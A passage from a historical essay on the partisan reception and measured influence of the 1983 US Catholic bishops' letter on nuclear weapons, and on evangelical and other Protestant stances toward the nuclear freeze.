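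Schlafly also objected to the letter's sources and endorsers. The bishops had relied on McGeorge Bundy and Paul Warnke, who had served Democratic presidents, and both men then publicly endorsed the letter, as did Robert McNamara. She left out the Republican officials on the witness list, including Reagan's secretary of defense. But readers also take endorsements as cues about a document's politics, and the bishops couldn't choose who endorsed theirs. McNamara's approval would have made a conservative who remembered him as the architect of the Vietnam War suspicious of the letter, whatever it said.

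Bernardin had answered the general charge while the letter was still in draft. "I reject out of hand that we have taken a leftward swing," he told Time. He accepted that the issues were partly political but thought bishops could still address them from a moral perspective. He said their central theme was respect for God's gift of life. That fairly describes their motives, but Schlafly's claim was also about effects, and a letter written for moral reasons can still help one party.

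*Bishops in the Dark*, by the conservative writer Dinesh D'Souza, mainly criticised the bishops' competence. It appeared in Crisis Magazine after the bishops had begun a second letter, on the economy. D'Souza telephoned or met several ordinary bishops and asked them about defence. One couldn't say how many American troops were in Europe. Another explained the Soviet military build-up by referring to *Megatrends*, a bestseller about the future, and several didn't know what share of the budget went on defence. D'Souza concluded that they had signed a document they didn't understand and that their staff in Washington had written it. Russell Shaw, the bishops' spokesman, conceded to him that the staff were "probably more liberal" than the bishops.

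D'Souza quoted only six bishops out of nearly 300, and he chose the quotations. His interviews with the staff also weaken his case. Edward Doherty, an adviser who worked on the letter, wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally and thought the final text far too hawkish. If the staff had controlled the bishops, Doherty should have been happier with it. The criticism is more damaging on particular policies, where most bishops were trusting experts and critics could fairly ask who had picked those experts. A bishop can teach that killing civilians is wrong without knowing the size of the defence budget, but he needs some facts to judge whether NATO can do without first use.

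The same argument continued for years. In 1988 the bishops issued a follow-up report opposing deployment of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. The general in charge of the programme complained that the bishops hadn't consulted his office. Bernardin replied sharply that the committee had spent "most of one day" with administration officials. In *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Bullert (1989) thought a day was far too little. The bishops had described themselves as teachers rather than technicians, but Bullert argued that this only made them more dependent on their staff.

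Bullert also worried about what happened to the 1983 letter after its publication. Novak had predicted that the left would use it for a "propaganda blitz". Matthew Murphy, the arms control official who had debated Archbishop Hunthausen, later wrote a book accusing dioceses of teaching the letter as a plea for pacifism. In Seattle, a diocesan workbook criticised just-war theory, on which the bishops had built their letter. Archbishop O'Connor, one of the letter's five drafters, wrote the foreword to Murphy's book, so even he thought that some Catholics were using the letter to teach something the bishops hadn't written. A Republican in a parish that taught it this way might have heard only that version.

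The critics' best evidence came in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, including the Pershing II. Bullert reports that Archbishop Joseph Ryan, who was responsible for Catholics in the armed forces, argued in 1988 that the two governments would never have signed it if the United States had followed the bishops' 1983 advice. He may well have been right. A freeze in 1983 would have kept the Pershing II out of Europe, and Moscow would then have had less reason to give up its own missiles, though Soviet politics had also changed a great deal by 1987. Either way, Ryan's argument is an objection to the bishops' judgment and has no bearing on whether they were partisan.

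### The consistent ethic of life

On December 6, 1983, Bernardin gave a lecture at Fordham University in New York that connected nuclear weapons to abortion. He had led the bishops' committee on war and had recently become chairman of their committee on abortion. He called for a "consistent ethic of life", which people soon nicknamed the "seamless garment".

The idea was already in the pastoral letter, so it wasn't improvised as a defence against conservatives. In the letter, the bishops asked how a society that accepts the killing of the unborn can be expected to feel revulsion at the killing of civilians in war. Bernardin turned this into an argument. Catholic teaching forbids anyone to kill innocent human beings directly and on purpose. This principle rules out bombing cities in war and, if an unborn child is also an innocent human being, it rules out abortion too. Someone who accepts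 the principle in one case therefore needs a reason to reject it in the other.

He then extended the ethic to capital punishment, the care of the dying and poverty. He argued that people who defend the right to life before birth should also support those who are hungry or homeless afterwards, though he said explicitly that these problems were distinct and that he wasn't equating them. The argument about poverty is looser, because failing to feed someone is a different act from killing them, and Catholics can disagree about which welfare policies work.

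The ethic gave each party something to reject. That could have helped the bishops, since a speaker who regularly annoys both sides is hard to dismiss as the agent of either. A Republican who admired their stand on abortion might have listened more patiently to them on missiles. But it could also have hurt them if voters judge a speaker by the position they dislike most, because Republicans would then have stopped listening to the bishops over the freeze and Democrats over abortion.

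Another difficulty was that the bishops' ethic, which looked balanced between the parties, was in practice stricter with Democrats. The bishops treated the ban on killing innocent people as binding, but their call for a halt to new weapons as only a prudential judgment. A Republican could therefore oppose abortion, reject the bombing of cities, support the MX missile and still claim to be consistent. A Democrat who voted for abortion rights could not make that claim as easily, because the usual defence was that the law need not forbid everything that is wrong, and the bishops rejected that defence for abortion.

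Many conservatives had the opposite fear, that a Democratic politician would cite good positions on war, poverty and the death penalty to excuse a bad one on abortion. Bernardin hadn't proposed that good positions could offset bad ones, but his argument was easy to misuse in this way.

### O'Connor and Ferraro

The 1984 election tested the idea within a year. O'Connor became archbishop of New York that March, and in June he told reporters that he didn't see how a Catholic in good conscience could vote for a candidate who explicitly supported abortion. In July Mondale chose Geraldine Ferraro, a Catholic congresswoman from New York, as his running mate. Ferraro accepted the Church's teaching on abortion for herself but opposed writing it into law.

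In September O'Connor accused Ferraro of misrepresenting the Church's teaching on abortion. He cited a 1982 letter in which she had told Catholic colleagues in Congress that the Catholic position on abortion was "not monolithic". She replied that she had been describing the opinions of Catholics, not the doctrine of the Church. The argument went on for days in the middle of the campaign. Mario Cuomo, the Catholic Democratic governor of New York, defended her side in a speech at the University of Notre Dame, arguing that a Catholic politician may accept the Church's teaching on abortion without trying to impose it by law.

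Voters could now see O'Connor, who had helped write the letter on nuclear weapons, in a public fight with the Democratic candidate for vice president, but no equivalent fight with Reagan over first use or the MX. O'Connor could appeal to a binding principle, while a bishop who wanted to confront Reagan had to rely mostly on prudential judgments.

Early in September, Archbishop Bernard Law of Boston and his fellow New England bishops called abortion the critical issue of the campaign and contrasted it with nuclear war, which they saw as only a future possibility. Bernardin disagreed, and at Georgetown University in October he again argued that voters should judge candidates on a broad range of issues, not just one. The conference's president, Bishop James Malone, repeated that the bishops did not endorse candidates. By then the bishops were publicly sending two messages, and voters in either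 party could choose the one that suited them.

Neither of the two predictions about the consistent ethic quite came true. The bishops showed that they weren't a branch of the Democratic Party by arguing about abortion, but this brought the freeze no visible Republican support. They didn't lose everyone either. D'Souza noticed that People for the American Way, a liberal group, had warned about mixing God and politics when O'Connor spoke about abortion, and then called the bishops' letters on war and the economy "valuable". Conservative Catholics who had defended the bishops on abortion now criticised them on defence. Each side seems to have kept its view of the issues and changed its view of the bishops to match, much as Kahan's subjects did with scientists.

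The freeze was therefore more closely identified with a party than the letter or the bishops were. By the end of 1984 it was a Democratic position, and it would have been one without the bishops. The letter came to be seen as somewhat partisan too, mainly among conservative Catholic writers and activists, who said openly that it served the Democrats. Liberals contributed to this by treating it as an endorsement of their campaign. Macmillan's teaching text still contains the claim that the freeze movement "won the support of the Catholic Church", just above an extract that includes the bishops' disclaimer about political initiatives. The bishops were harder to identify with a party, and after O'Connor's quarrel with Ferraro few people could have thought they supported Mondale.

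## Did the letter change what American Catholics thought?

In December 1984 the *National Catholic Reporter*, a Catholic newspaper, ran "Bishops' Peace Pastoral Blew It", an article by Robert Bobbett of Las Vegas. Chic Hecht, a Republican senator from Nevada, had it reprinted in the Congressional Record (1985). Four months after Bobbett's article, the newspaper published the opposite view in "Why the Peace Pastoral Did Not Bomb", by Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist who had found a large change in Catholic opinion on military spending.

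Three years after the letter came out, an official of the bishops' conference said that nobody had yet surveyed its effects. In the fullest study, *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, the political scientist Kenneth Wald (1992) re-examined Greeley's numbers and concluded that the letter had set off a "sharp but short-lived" reaction among Catholics against military spending.

### Greeley's 20 points

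Greeley used the General Social Survey, a national survey run by the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago. Interviewers ask whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each of several national problems, including "the military, armaments and defense". Between 1983 and 1984, the share of Catholics who answered "too much" on that item rose by about 20 percentage points.

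The timing fits the letter reasonably well. NORC interviewed people each spring in the 1970s, according to *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (1980). If it kept to that schedule, it collected the 1983 answers just before or around the time of the bishops' vote in May, and the 1984 answers about a year later. But 1983 isn't a clean baseline, because newspapers had been covering the drafts since 1982. Dissent's *The Bishops and the Bomb* raised the possibility that the second draft may have already helped the freeze win in eight of the nine states that voted on it in November 1982, but said nobody knew.

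Americans in general were also turning against military spending. Smith (1999), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-1998*, gives the answers of all adults, whatever their religion:

| Year | Too little on the military | Too much on the military |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| 1982 | 31.2% | 31.6% |
| 1983 | 25.5% | 34.3% |
| 1984 | 17.8% | 39.1% |
| 1985 | 15.5% | 42.0% |
| 1986 | 17.1% | 38.7% |

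Most of this change came before the bishops approved the letter. Support for higher spending fell by half between 1980 and 1982, which NORC described as by far the largest shift on any question in the survey's first 14 years. So a rise among Catholics would prove little about the letter's effect if the rise was just as fast among everyone else.

Other Americans don't seem to have shifted as Catholics did. The national figure for "too much" rose by 4.8 points between 1983 and 1984. If Catholics were about a quarter of adults, a 20-point rise among them would account for 5 points, and everyone else, taken together, would hardly have moved. This check is rough because Smith's series merges two versions of the question from 1984 onwards, but it counts against explanations that rely on events everyone lived through, such as the arrival of new American missiles in Europe in late 1983.

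Wald had two better reasons to credit the letter. Catholic opinion on domestic spending stayed about the same, so Catholics hadn't simply become more liberal. And Catholics with strong ties to the Church were the most receptive to its message, whereas earlier researchers had mostly found that more devout Catholics were more hawkish. Catholics were the largest denomination in the country, yet they made up only 1% of conscientious objectors in the two world wars. A general swing against Reagan's defence budget wouldn't explain why devout Catholics led it.

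This can be consistent with the experiments that Sarkar and Coppock reanalysed, in which religious messages had about the same effect on more and less devout people. Everyone in an experiment receives the message, but in ordinary life Catholics who go to Mass every week and read a diocesan newspaper are more likely to come across a bishops' letter. They can therefore change more as a group even if they are no easier to persuade.

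### Problems with the survey question

Wald conceded that the question "leaves much to be desired" as a test of the letter, because it is about military spending, not nuclear weapons. He still thought it was usable, because armaments include nuclear weapons, the letter was hostile to weapons spending in general, and the bishops had called for cuts in both nuclear and non-nuclear arsenals. It is still an imprecise test. The bishops had also accepted that NATO might have to spend more on conventional forces to give up first use, so a Catholic who followed the letter closely could have answered "too little".

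The survey also draws a new sample each year, so Greeley's data can't show whether any individual changed their mind. He compared two groups of Catholics interviewed a year apart, and some of the difference between their answers could be chance.

Chance matters more than usual here because in 1984 NORC gave different versions of its list to three parts of the sample. Some items had neutral wording and others made the spending sound worthwhile, and NORC's researchers wanted to know how much this affected the answers, as Smith (1984) explains in *A Preliminary Analysis of Methodological Experiments on the 1984 GSS*. One group heard the old phrase, "the military, armaments and defense", another heard "national defense", and the third heard "strengthening national defense".

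On some subjects the wording made a large difference. Only 18% wanted to spend more on "assistance to big cities", but 45% did on "solving the problems of the big cities". The three versions of the military question produced no significant difference in the sample as a whole. Smith suggested that people might have firmer opinions about military spending than about cities.

The experiment left Greeley with a small sample, though, because he used only the people who had heard the old wording. Smith puts each group at about 350 to 450 people, which would include roughly 100 Catholics. A percentage based on 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Even if the 1983 figure were exactly right, the true rise could have been closer to 10 points or to 30. A 20-point rise is too large to dismiss as chance, but it is only a rough estimate.

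Henry Kenski and William Lockwood raised a more specific objection in 1988. They compared Catholics' and Protestants' answers to all three versions of the 1984 question, controlling for other characteristics, and found a significant difference only with the old wording. They concluded that the wording had produced this gap and that Catholics and Protestants thought much alike about defence spending.

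Wald replied that the old wording was the better question because it was more precise and specific. His argument has some merit, since the bishops objected to the arms race but upheld a government's duty to defend its people. A Catholic who had absorbed their message might well react to "armaments" and not to "national defense". But Wald offered this explanation after seeing the results, and somebody could also have found a reason if the gap had appeared only on "national defense".

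Kenski and Lockwood's objection also has weaknesses. Greeley compared people who heard the old wording in 1984 with people who heard the same wording in 1983, so the change of wording can't have produced the rise. With only about 100 Catholics in each group, a real difference of 8 or 10 points from Protestants could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Wald found that answers to the old wording and to "national defense" had the same distribution, merged them, and got percentages only slightly different from Greeley's. If Catholics had reacted to the word "armaments" alone, merging the groups should have changed the figures more. The rise was probably real, though its size is uncertain.

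The letter had no lasting effect on the gap between Catholics and Protestants over defence spending. In 1985 Gallup found Catholics 5 percentage points more likely than Protestants to think the country was spending too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter. Wald took this as further evidence that the reaction was brief.

However, the national share answering "too much" rose again in 1985, to 42%. If Catholics and Protestants were drawing closer together while that share rose, at least some of the narrowing came from other Americans moving towards the view Catholics had reached a year earlier. Nothing suggests that the bishops' letter caused that movement.

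### How many Catholics heard about it

By 1987, fewer than a third of Catholics said they were familiar with *The Challenge of Peace*. Wald found this unsurprising, given how little attention most people pay to public affairs. He cited a finding that six times as many Americans could identify the judge on the television programme *The People's Court* as could name the chief justice of the Supreme Court.

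More Catholics may have known about the letter when it was in the news. Jim Castelli, who wrote a book about it, made this point in U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988), where he called the 1987 figure misleading on its own. But even if a third of Catholics knew about the letter in 1984, about 60% of them would have had to switch to "too much" to produce a 20-point rise, assuming nobody else changed their view. Hardly any message is that persuasive, so awareness must have been much higher in 1984, the rise must have been much smaller than 20 points, or the letter's ideas must have reached people who had never heard of it.

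Wald thought the bishops' ideas might have become conventional wisdom by 1987, and that Catholics could have picked them up without knowing where they came from. Even people who rejected the clergy's guidance on principle might have done so.

A campaigner would welcome that, but people who hope a church can keep a cause out of party politics usually have something else in mind. A Republican who doesn't know what the bishops think can't take a cue from them, and he feels no conflict between his church and his party.

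Parish priests were the obvious people to tell Catholics about the letter, but most seem not to have done so. In a survey of the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10% of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. In a 1989 national survey, 28% of Catholics said they had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, the lowest figure for any of the six political issues covered and almost the same as the figure for Protestants. Bernardin had asked Catholics to see nuclear weapons and abortion as parts of one ethic, but more than 70% had heard from the clergy about abortion, far more than had heard about disarmament. Similar shares had heard about homelessness and sexual behaviour.

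The bishops' conference bears some of the responsibility. Wald cites an official who said the conference acted as a clearing-house for information and gave parishes no programmes or guidelines for discussing the letter. While the bishops were still drafting the letter, an observer quoted in Time warned that it would have minimal long-term effect if it ended up in a file cabinet.

The bishops gave a different account in 1993, when the USCCB wrote that the letter had led to "spirited debate and constructive dialogue" in dioceses and parishes, and that schools, universities and the armed forces had used it widely. Both accounts could be true, because the letter could have become a standard text for students and officers even if most churchgoers never heard a sermon about it. But students and officers are a small part of the electorate, and many of them would have followed the nuclear debate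 anyway.

### Did it help that the message came from bishops?

Researchers in the 1980s also studied whether people were more willing to accept an argument about nuclear weapons if they knew that religious leaders supported it. Tamney and Johnson (1985), in *Christianity and the Nuclear Issue*, questioned 393 people in and around Muncie, Indiana. Catholics were more likely than Protestants to favour a freeze. People who knew that their church's leaders had supported a freeze were also more likely to favour one than people who did not know. Neither result changed when the researchers controlled for nonreligious characteristics.

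The result about awareness is what a source cue would produce, but the causation could just as easily run the other way. A Catholic who already liked the freeze had more reason to notice and remember that the bishops agreed with him. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

Wald interpreted the same study differently. He cited it alongside an experiment by Bruce McKeown and James Carlson, published in 1987, and wrote that knowing the bishops were the source seemed neither to help nor to hinder acceptance of the letter's message. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with Tamney and Johnson's summary. He may have had a narrower comparison in mind, since knowing that one's church leaders favour a freeze differs from knowing who wrote a particular argument.

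McKeown and Carlson's experiment deserves more weight on this point because the researchers assigned the information at random, so who received it didn't depend on people's earlier opinions. Sarkar and Coppock call it the first experiment on religion and politics they could find, and they describe its result as null. They couldn't obtain the original data, so they left the experiment out of their averages, but they judged its result consistent with them. The next experiment they found came 23 years later, so it seems nobody repeated the test while the freeze was still being debated.

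A null result is partly good news for the bishops, because it gives no sign that their name drove people away, as one might fear if the public had come to see them as Democrats. But it also suggests that their authority added little to the arguments, most of which were available elsewhere.

### Catholic support for the freeze

Castelli reported that 70% to 84% of Catholics supported the freeze in Gallup's surveys between 1982 and 1984, and that Gallup consistently found more support among Catholics than in any other religious group. In a 1983 University of Notre Dame study, 92% of Catholics supported it. Castelli attributed the difference to the letter, because the Notre Dame researchers surveyed Catholics when publicity about the letter was at its peak.

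But the two sets of figures come from different groups of Catholics. Gallup counted anyone who called themselves Catholic. The Los Angeles Times' *Many Catholics Back Married Priests, Easing of Divorce Rules* reports that the Notre Dame researchers took their sample of 2,667 people from the membership rolls of 36 parishes and described them as active, regular worshippers. Active parishioners might have favored a freeze more than other Catholics did even before the letter. Showing that the letter changed opinion would require asking the same kind of Catholics the same question before and after it.

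The Notre Dame parishioners didn't always agree with the Church. Most rejected its ban on contraception, and most wanted to allow married men to become priests. The researchers said these Catholics felt comfortable choosing which teachings to accept, so obedience alone probably doesn't explain their support for a freeze.

Castelli thought that bishops very often take positions most American Catholics already hold. He dated Catholic dovishness to mid-1966, when Catholics turned against the Vietnam War. If he was right, the bishops had less persuading to do than Greeley's headline implies, and their letter was popular partly because they judged their audience well.

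U.S. Catholic found similar attitudes when it surveyed its readers in 1988. About 94% supported gradual disarmament or a bilateral freeze, but only 20% wanted unilateral U.S. disarmament. Four in five wanted the bishops to maintain or strengthen their opposition to nuclear weapons. Readers who answer a Catholic magazine's questionnaire are hardly typical of American Catholics, but the results show that the bishops still had this audience's goodwill after the letter.

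### Republican and Democratic Catholics

None of this shows that the partisan gap narrowed. Greeley and Wald studied the difference between Catholics and Protestants, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the 1984 jump by party. The letter would have widened the gap if most of the Catholics who changed their views were Democrats and narrowed it if most were Republicans, but Greeley's figures don't distinguish between the two cases.

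The General Social Survey records people's party as well as their religion, but its sample of Catholics is too small to split reliably by party. Of the 100 or so Catholics who heard the old wording in 1984, perhaps 25 would have been Republicans, and a percentage based on 25 people has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way.

The Notre Dame figure is more informative about Republicans, even without a breakdown by party. Only 8% of those parishioners did not support the freeze. If a quarter of them were Republicans, about two-thirds of the Republicans must have supported it, even if the entire 8% were Republicans. The freeze was therefore almost certainly cross-partisan among active Catholics in 1983. Gallup's lowest figure, 70%, is too low to show the same for Catholics in general, because the other 30% could have included every Catholic Republican.

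That shows how much support there was in both parties, but not whether the letter produced it. The share of Catholics in each party would also have limited the bishops' influence, even if their letter had been very persuasive. Catholics in the early 1980s were more likely to be Democrats than Republicans. If they made up 30% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans, and the letter raised support among Catholics in both parties by 20 points, support would rise by 6 points among all Democrats and 4 points among all Republicans, widening the partisan gap by 2 points.

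Under those assumptions, the letter would have narrowed the gap only if it had moved Catholic Republicans more than one and a half times as far as Catholic Democrats. If it had moved Catholic Republicans by 30 points and Catholic Democrats by 10, the national gap would have shrunk by 3 points, and most pollsters would have missed it. A church that speaks mainly to its own members has a limited effect on the gap between two national parties. To do more, the bishops would have needed Protestants, who made up most of the Republican Party, to listen to them or to hear something similar from their own churches.

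## Where did Protestants and Latter-day Saints stand on nuclear weapons?

Protestant leaders gave their followers conflicting advice about nuclear weapons. Several large denominations endorsed a freeze, while the well-known television preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned against it. Both sides courted evangelicals, because nobody yet knew what most of them thought. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are often called Mormons, had already opposed a nuclear missile project in its region in 1981, and the Reagan administration dropped the plan five months later.

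### Reagan's appeal to evangelicals

On December 3, 1982, Robert Dugan, who ran the Washington office of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), invited President Reagan to speak at its next convention, in Orlando, Florida. He suggested that Reagan talk about national defence because some prominent evangelicals were trying to win others over to a nuclear freeze. Dugan's letters are in the Reagan Library folder *Evangelicals (1 of 7)*.

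Dugan was blunter with Reagan's staff. He wrote that the National Council of Churches, an alliance of mostly liberal Protestant and Orthodox churches, was already on the left and that the Catholic bishops were drifting the same way. Evangelicals, he wrote, were undecided and were "potentially, a major bloc of support for the Administration". His office was working behind the scenes to slow the drift towards a freeze, partly by influencing evangelical magazines.

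Two White House advisers who dealt with religious groups wrote a memo recommending that Reagan discuss school prayer, abortion and infanticide in his speech of March 8, 1983. The memo didn't mention the nuclear freeze. Reagan covered all three subjects and turned to the Soviet Union only towards the end of the address, now known as the *"Evil Empire" Speech* (1983).

Reagan called a nuclear freeze "a very dangerous fraud". He argued that stopping at current levels would leave the Soviets no reason to negotiate seriously in Geneva, where he had proposed halving strategic ballistic missiles and abolishing a whole class of medium-range ones. He said a freeze would also reward the Soviet build-up and stop the United States from replacing ageing weapons. In his view, an honest freeze would need long negotiations over what to limit and how to check it, and he thought the proposed version would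 be almost impossible to verify.

None of this depended on religion. The point about verification was fair, because campaigners wanted an immediate, verifiable freeze, and working out the inspections would have taken time. But the deep cuts Reagan preferred needed inspections too.

Reagan's religious argument was about pride. He warned the ministers against declaring themselves above the dispute and blaming both sides equally, which he said meant ignoring "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire". In effect, he told an organisation that had taken no position on the freeze that neutrality could be a sin. He also asked them to speak out against people who would leave the United States militarily and morally inferior, and to resist pressure to withhold support from his defence policy.

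Reagan spent most of the speech agreeing with his audience about abortion, school prayer and the family, and criticising secular liberals who disagreed. He didn't mention the Democrats, but a listener could easily conclude that the freeze was another of those liberals' causes.

The audience interrupted Reagan with applause about 18 times, according to Christianity Today's *Reagan Courts Evangelical Clout against Nuclear Freeze*. Arthur Gay, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, sat on the stage and did not applaud the remarks about the freeze. He estimated that at least a quarter of the association's members rejected either all war or all nuclear war, since the association included pacifist churches such as the Mennonites. Reagan left to the hymn "Onward Christian Soldiers", which his aides had insisted on and the organisers thought too militant.

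Two theologians also debated nuclear weapons at the convention. Harold O. J. Brown defended deterrence and warned that a freeze might bind only the United States. Ronald Sider, the president of Evangelicals for Social Action, replied that threatening to use the weapons was as immoral as using them. The NAE sided with neither. Sider was disappointed and wanted the NAE to study the question for several years, as carefully as the Catholic bishops had.

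Other leaders preferred to avoid the subject. Thomas Zimmerman, who headed the Assemblies of God, the association's largest member denomination, objected when reporters called his church hawkish. He said the church hadn't grown by taking up issues on which people could reasonably disagree. Avoiding a dispute keeps a church's members together, but it also leaves them to follow politicians on the issue.

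### Falwell's campaign against the freeze

Falwell, a Baptist pastor from Lynchburg, Virginia, led the Moral Majority, a political organisation for religious conservatives. In late 1982 he announced a series of prime-time television programmes on the nuclear freeze, El Salvador and the Soviet threat, and asked his followers to help pay for them. They gave more than $14 million in barely a month, according to Facing South's *The Appeal of the New Right* (1984). He also sent a fundraising letter against the "freeze-niks" in Washington.

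In May 1983 the Moral Majority asked supporters to telephone a Democratic fundraising telethon to say they backed President Reagan. Christianity Today's *Moral Majority Disrupts the Democratic Party Telethon* (1983) quotes the group's warning that the money raised would elect "liberal, anti-family, pro-homosexual, pro-nuclear freeze, pro-abortion candidates". Even for supporters who had never thought about missiles, the warning linked the freeze to the Democrats and to the other causes on the list. The Moral Majority's spokesman, Cal Thomas, denied that it was a Republican organisation and said many conservative Democrats supported it. That may have been true of its members, but the group was asking them to help one party against the other.

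Falwell's opponents also used him as a cue. Time described a television advertisement from the 1984 campaign that invited viewers to a "party" given by Reagan and Falwell. Guests had to believe in, among other things, "No mutually verifiable nuclear freeze". Falwell's opposition gave viewers who disliked him a reason to support the freeze, so he probably helped tie it to the Democrats among both his supporters and his opponents.

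Falwell was at least willing to let his followers hear the other side. In October 1983 he brought Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the nuclear freeze in the Senate, to Lynchburg on his private jet. Kennedy told an audience of 5,000 why he disagreed with the Moral Majority about the freeze and abortion. Christianity Today's *Ted Kennedy Is a Hit in Falwell's Lynchburg* (1983) reports that he received a standing ovation, though the audience may have applauded his courage without changing their opinions.

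### Evangelicals who wanted arms control

Billy Graham, the most famous evangelist in the country, had once sounded much like Reagan. "Either Communism must die, or Christianity must die," he wrote in 1954, as quoted in Time's *At a conference, Billy Graham glosses over Soviet persecution*. By the late 1970s he was more afraid of nuclear war. He supported the SALT II treaty and hoped for what he called "SALT X", the complete abolition of nuclear weapons.

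In 1979, Billy Graham explained why he had changed his mind about the nuclear arms race to Michaelson and Wallis in *A Change of Heart*, an interview for *Sojourners*, the magazine of a left-leaning evangelical community in Washington. He said he had met foreign leaders who were pessimistic about the arms race, had gone back to the Bible, and was thinking about the world his 14 grandchildren would live in. He admitted that he had sometimes "confused the kingdom of God with the American way of life". He was not a pacifist, and he opposed unilateral disarmament.

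Graham and Reagan both started from the doctrine that human beings are sinful. Graham concluded that some ruler would eventually use nuclear weapons, and asked what guarantee there was against another Hitler. Reagan saw sin as a reason to distrust the Soviet government and stay well armed. The doctrine doesn't establish which danger is greater. Religious language may have made it easier for evangelicals to listen to either man, but it didn't lead them to a single policy.

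In May 1982 Graham repeated his views at a Soviet-sponsored religious conference in Moscow. The White House had reportedly asked him to stay away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Billy Graham on hand in Moscow A-war meeting*. In his speech, printed as *Graham's Mission to Moscow*, he called for mutual and verifiable reductions and pointed out that nations had agreed to ban poison gas after the First World War. He offered no detailed plan, because he didn't feel competent to write one and because people could mistake specific proposals for political ones.

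Graham's position was general, which made it hard to call him a Democrat but also meant that few people had to change their minds to agree with him. Reagan told evangelicals in Orlando that he too hoped for the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The Catholic bishops took more specific positions and had more trouble with the administration as a result.

Graham's example still influenced evangelicals. Gay said that people began to listen when Graham "had the courage to be a leader and take flak". In 1978 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution on nuclear arms control and peacemaking, which Parham (2018) had helped write, and a peace conference followed in 1979. Graham told *Sojourners* that he had encouraged evangelicals to make such statements.

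Sojourners was much more confrontational. In September 1982 it led its fourth annual protest against a weapons exhibition at a Washington hotel. Its publicity called it a sin to build nuclear weapons and threaten to use them. The NAE kept its distance, but Douglas Badger of the Christian Action Council, an anti-abortion group, supported the protest, so the movement wasn't confined to people who were liberal on every issue.

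The same autumn, Sider and Richard Taylor published *Nuclear Holocaust and Christian Hope*. A Christianity Today article in the Reagan Library's *Evangelicals (2 of 7)* summarises their case. Both men were pacifists, but they tested nuclear war against just-war theory, which most Christians accept. They thought a nuclear war might have a just cause and be a last resort, but would fail five other conditions. The Catholic bishops had also been troubled by three of these: civilians, proportionality and the hope of success. Sider and Taylor added that a nuclear war would probably begin undeclared, and that its motive would be revenge, since deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate.

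Unlike the bishops, they rejected deterrence altogether. They wanted the United States to train its citizens to resist an invasion without violence. This went far beyond a freeze, and most evangelicals were unlikely to accept it.

A conference on peacemaking in Pasadena, California, drew 1,400 evangelicals in May 1983. The NAE co-sponsored it, and Dugan had told the White House he was trying to ensure that conservatives would be heard there. Brown and two other prominent defenders of "peace through strength" declined invitations, as did the head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Brown worried that the meeting might tilt to the left, but conservatives made that more likely by staying away.

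Evangelicals also debated the Catholic letter, but they did not reach a common position on it. In 1984 the political scientist Dean Curry published a collection of their responses, *Evangelicals and the Bishops' Pastoral Letter*, whose contributors disagreed about deterrence.

### What ordinary evangelicals thought

The NAE commissioned a Gallup poll when its officials realised that nobody had reliable figures on evangelical opinion. Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in mid-May 1983, two months after Reagan's speech. It counted people as evangelicals if they said they were born again, believed the Bible was God's inspired word and had urged others to believe in Christ. The table gives the results as reported in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues*.

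| | Evangelicals | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Favour a mutual, verifiable freeze | 60% | 75% of non-evangelicals |
| Oppose it | 18% | 16% of non-evangelicals |
| No opinion on it | 22% | 9% of non-evangelicals |
| Approve of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms | 41% | 43% of the public |
| Disapprove | 26% | 34% of the public |
| Favour a unilateral freeze | 15% | 22% of the public |

Reagan and Falwell had not persuaded most evangelicals to oppose a freeze. Among people who gave an opinion, 77% of evangelicals and 82% of other Americans supported one. Evangelicals differed mainly in being more likely to have no opinion. The survey included only about 260 evangelicals, so each of their percentages has a margin of error of about 6 points. Even allowing for that, the 18% of all evangelicals surveyed who opposed a freeze were far short of a majority.

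Jim Bell, who analysed the poll for the NAE, thought this support was largely hypothetical. Three-quarters of evangelicals doubted the Soviets would allow inspections, and more than half thought falling behind in nuclear weapons was a bigger risk than the arms race. Bell was probably right that many were endorsing an agreement they didn't expect to see. But a similar share of the general public also doubted the Soviets would allow inspections, so this doubt doesn't show that evangelicals' support was less sincere than other people's.

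The poll has no breakdown by party, but evangelicals were not yet a Republican bloc. Other Gallup polls at the time found that 57% of them called themselves Democrats, compared with 49% of all voters. Even if every evangelical who opposed a freeze came from the other 43%, more than half of that group did not oppose it. Some of them had no opinion, so this doesn't prove that most evangelical Republicans wanted a freeze, but it does show that Falwell was speaking for a minority of evangelicals when he used "pro-nuclear freeze" as an insult.

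Dugan took the results as a sign that evangelical leaders were unlikely to adopt a position on the freeze. A leader who wanted to endorse it could just as easily have cited the 60%. Without a poll from before the speech, no one can tell whether Reagan had reduced support for the freeze or merely failed to build opposition to it.

Churches weren't doing much to help the undecided. A later NAE survey found that few evangelical congregations discussed war and peace, according to Christianity Today's *New Program Will Help Churches Study War and Peace*. Those that did tended to use material that argued for one side. Catholic pastors had also mostly avoided the subject, even though they had an official letter from their bishops to preach on.

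### The Methodist bishops

In 1986 the bishops of the United Methodist Church issued their own letter, *In Defense of Creation*. They rejected any use of nuclear weapons. They also rejected deterrence, which the Catholic bishops had accepted as a temporary measure, under certain conditions.

They were also less likely to surprise anyone. Their church belonged to the National Council of Churches, which Dugan had placed on the left four years earlier, and the freeze had been Democratic policy since 1984. A sceptical Republican learns very little when a church already seen as liberal takes a position already seen as liberal.

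### The Latter-day Saints and the MX missile

The MX was a large new missile with ten warheads. The Air Force worried that the Soviets could destroy American missiles in their silos in a surprise attack, so in 1979 Jimmy Carter's administration proposed to hide 200 MX missiles among about 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Trucks would move the missiles between shelters, so the Soviets would have to attack every one to be sure of hitting all the missiles.

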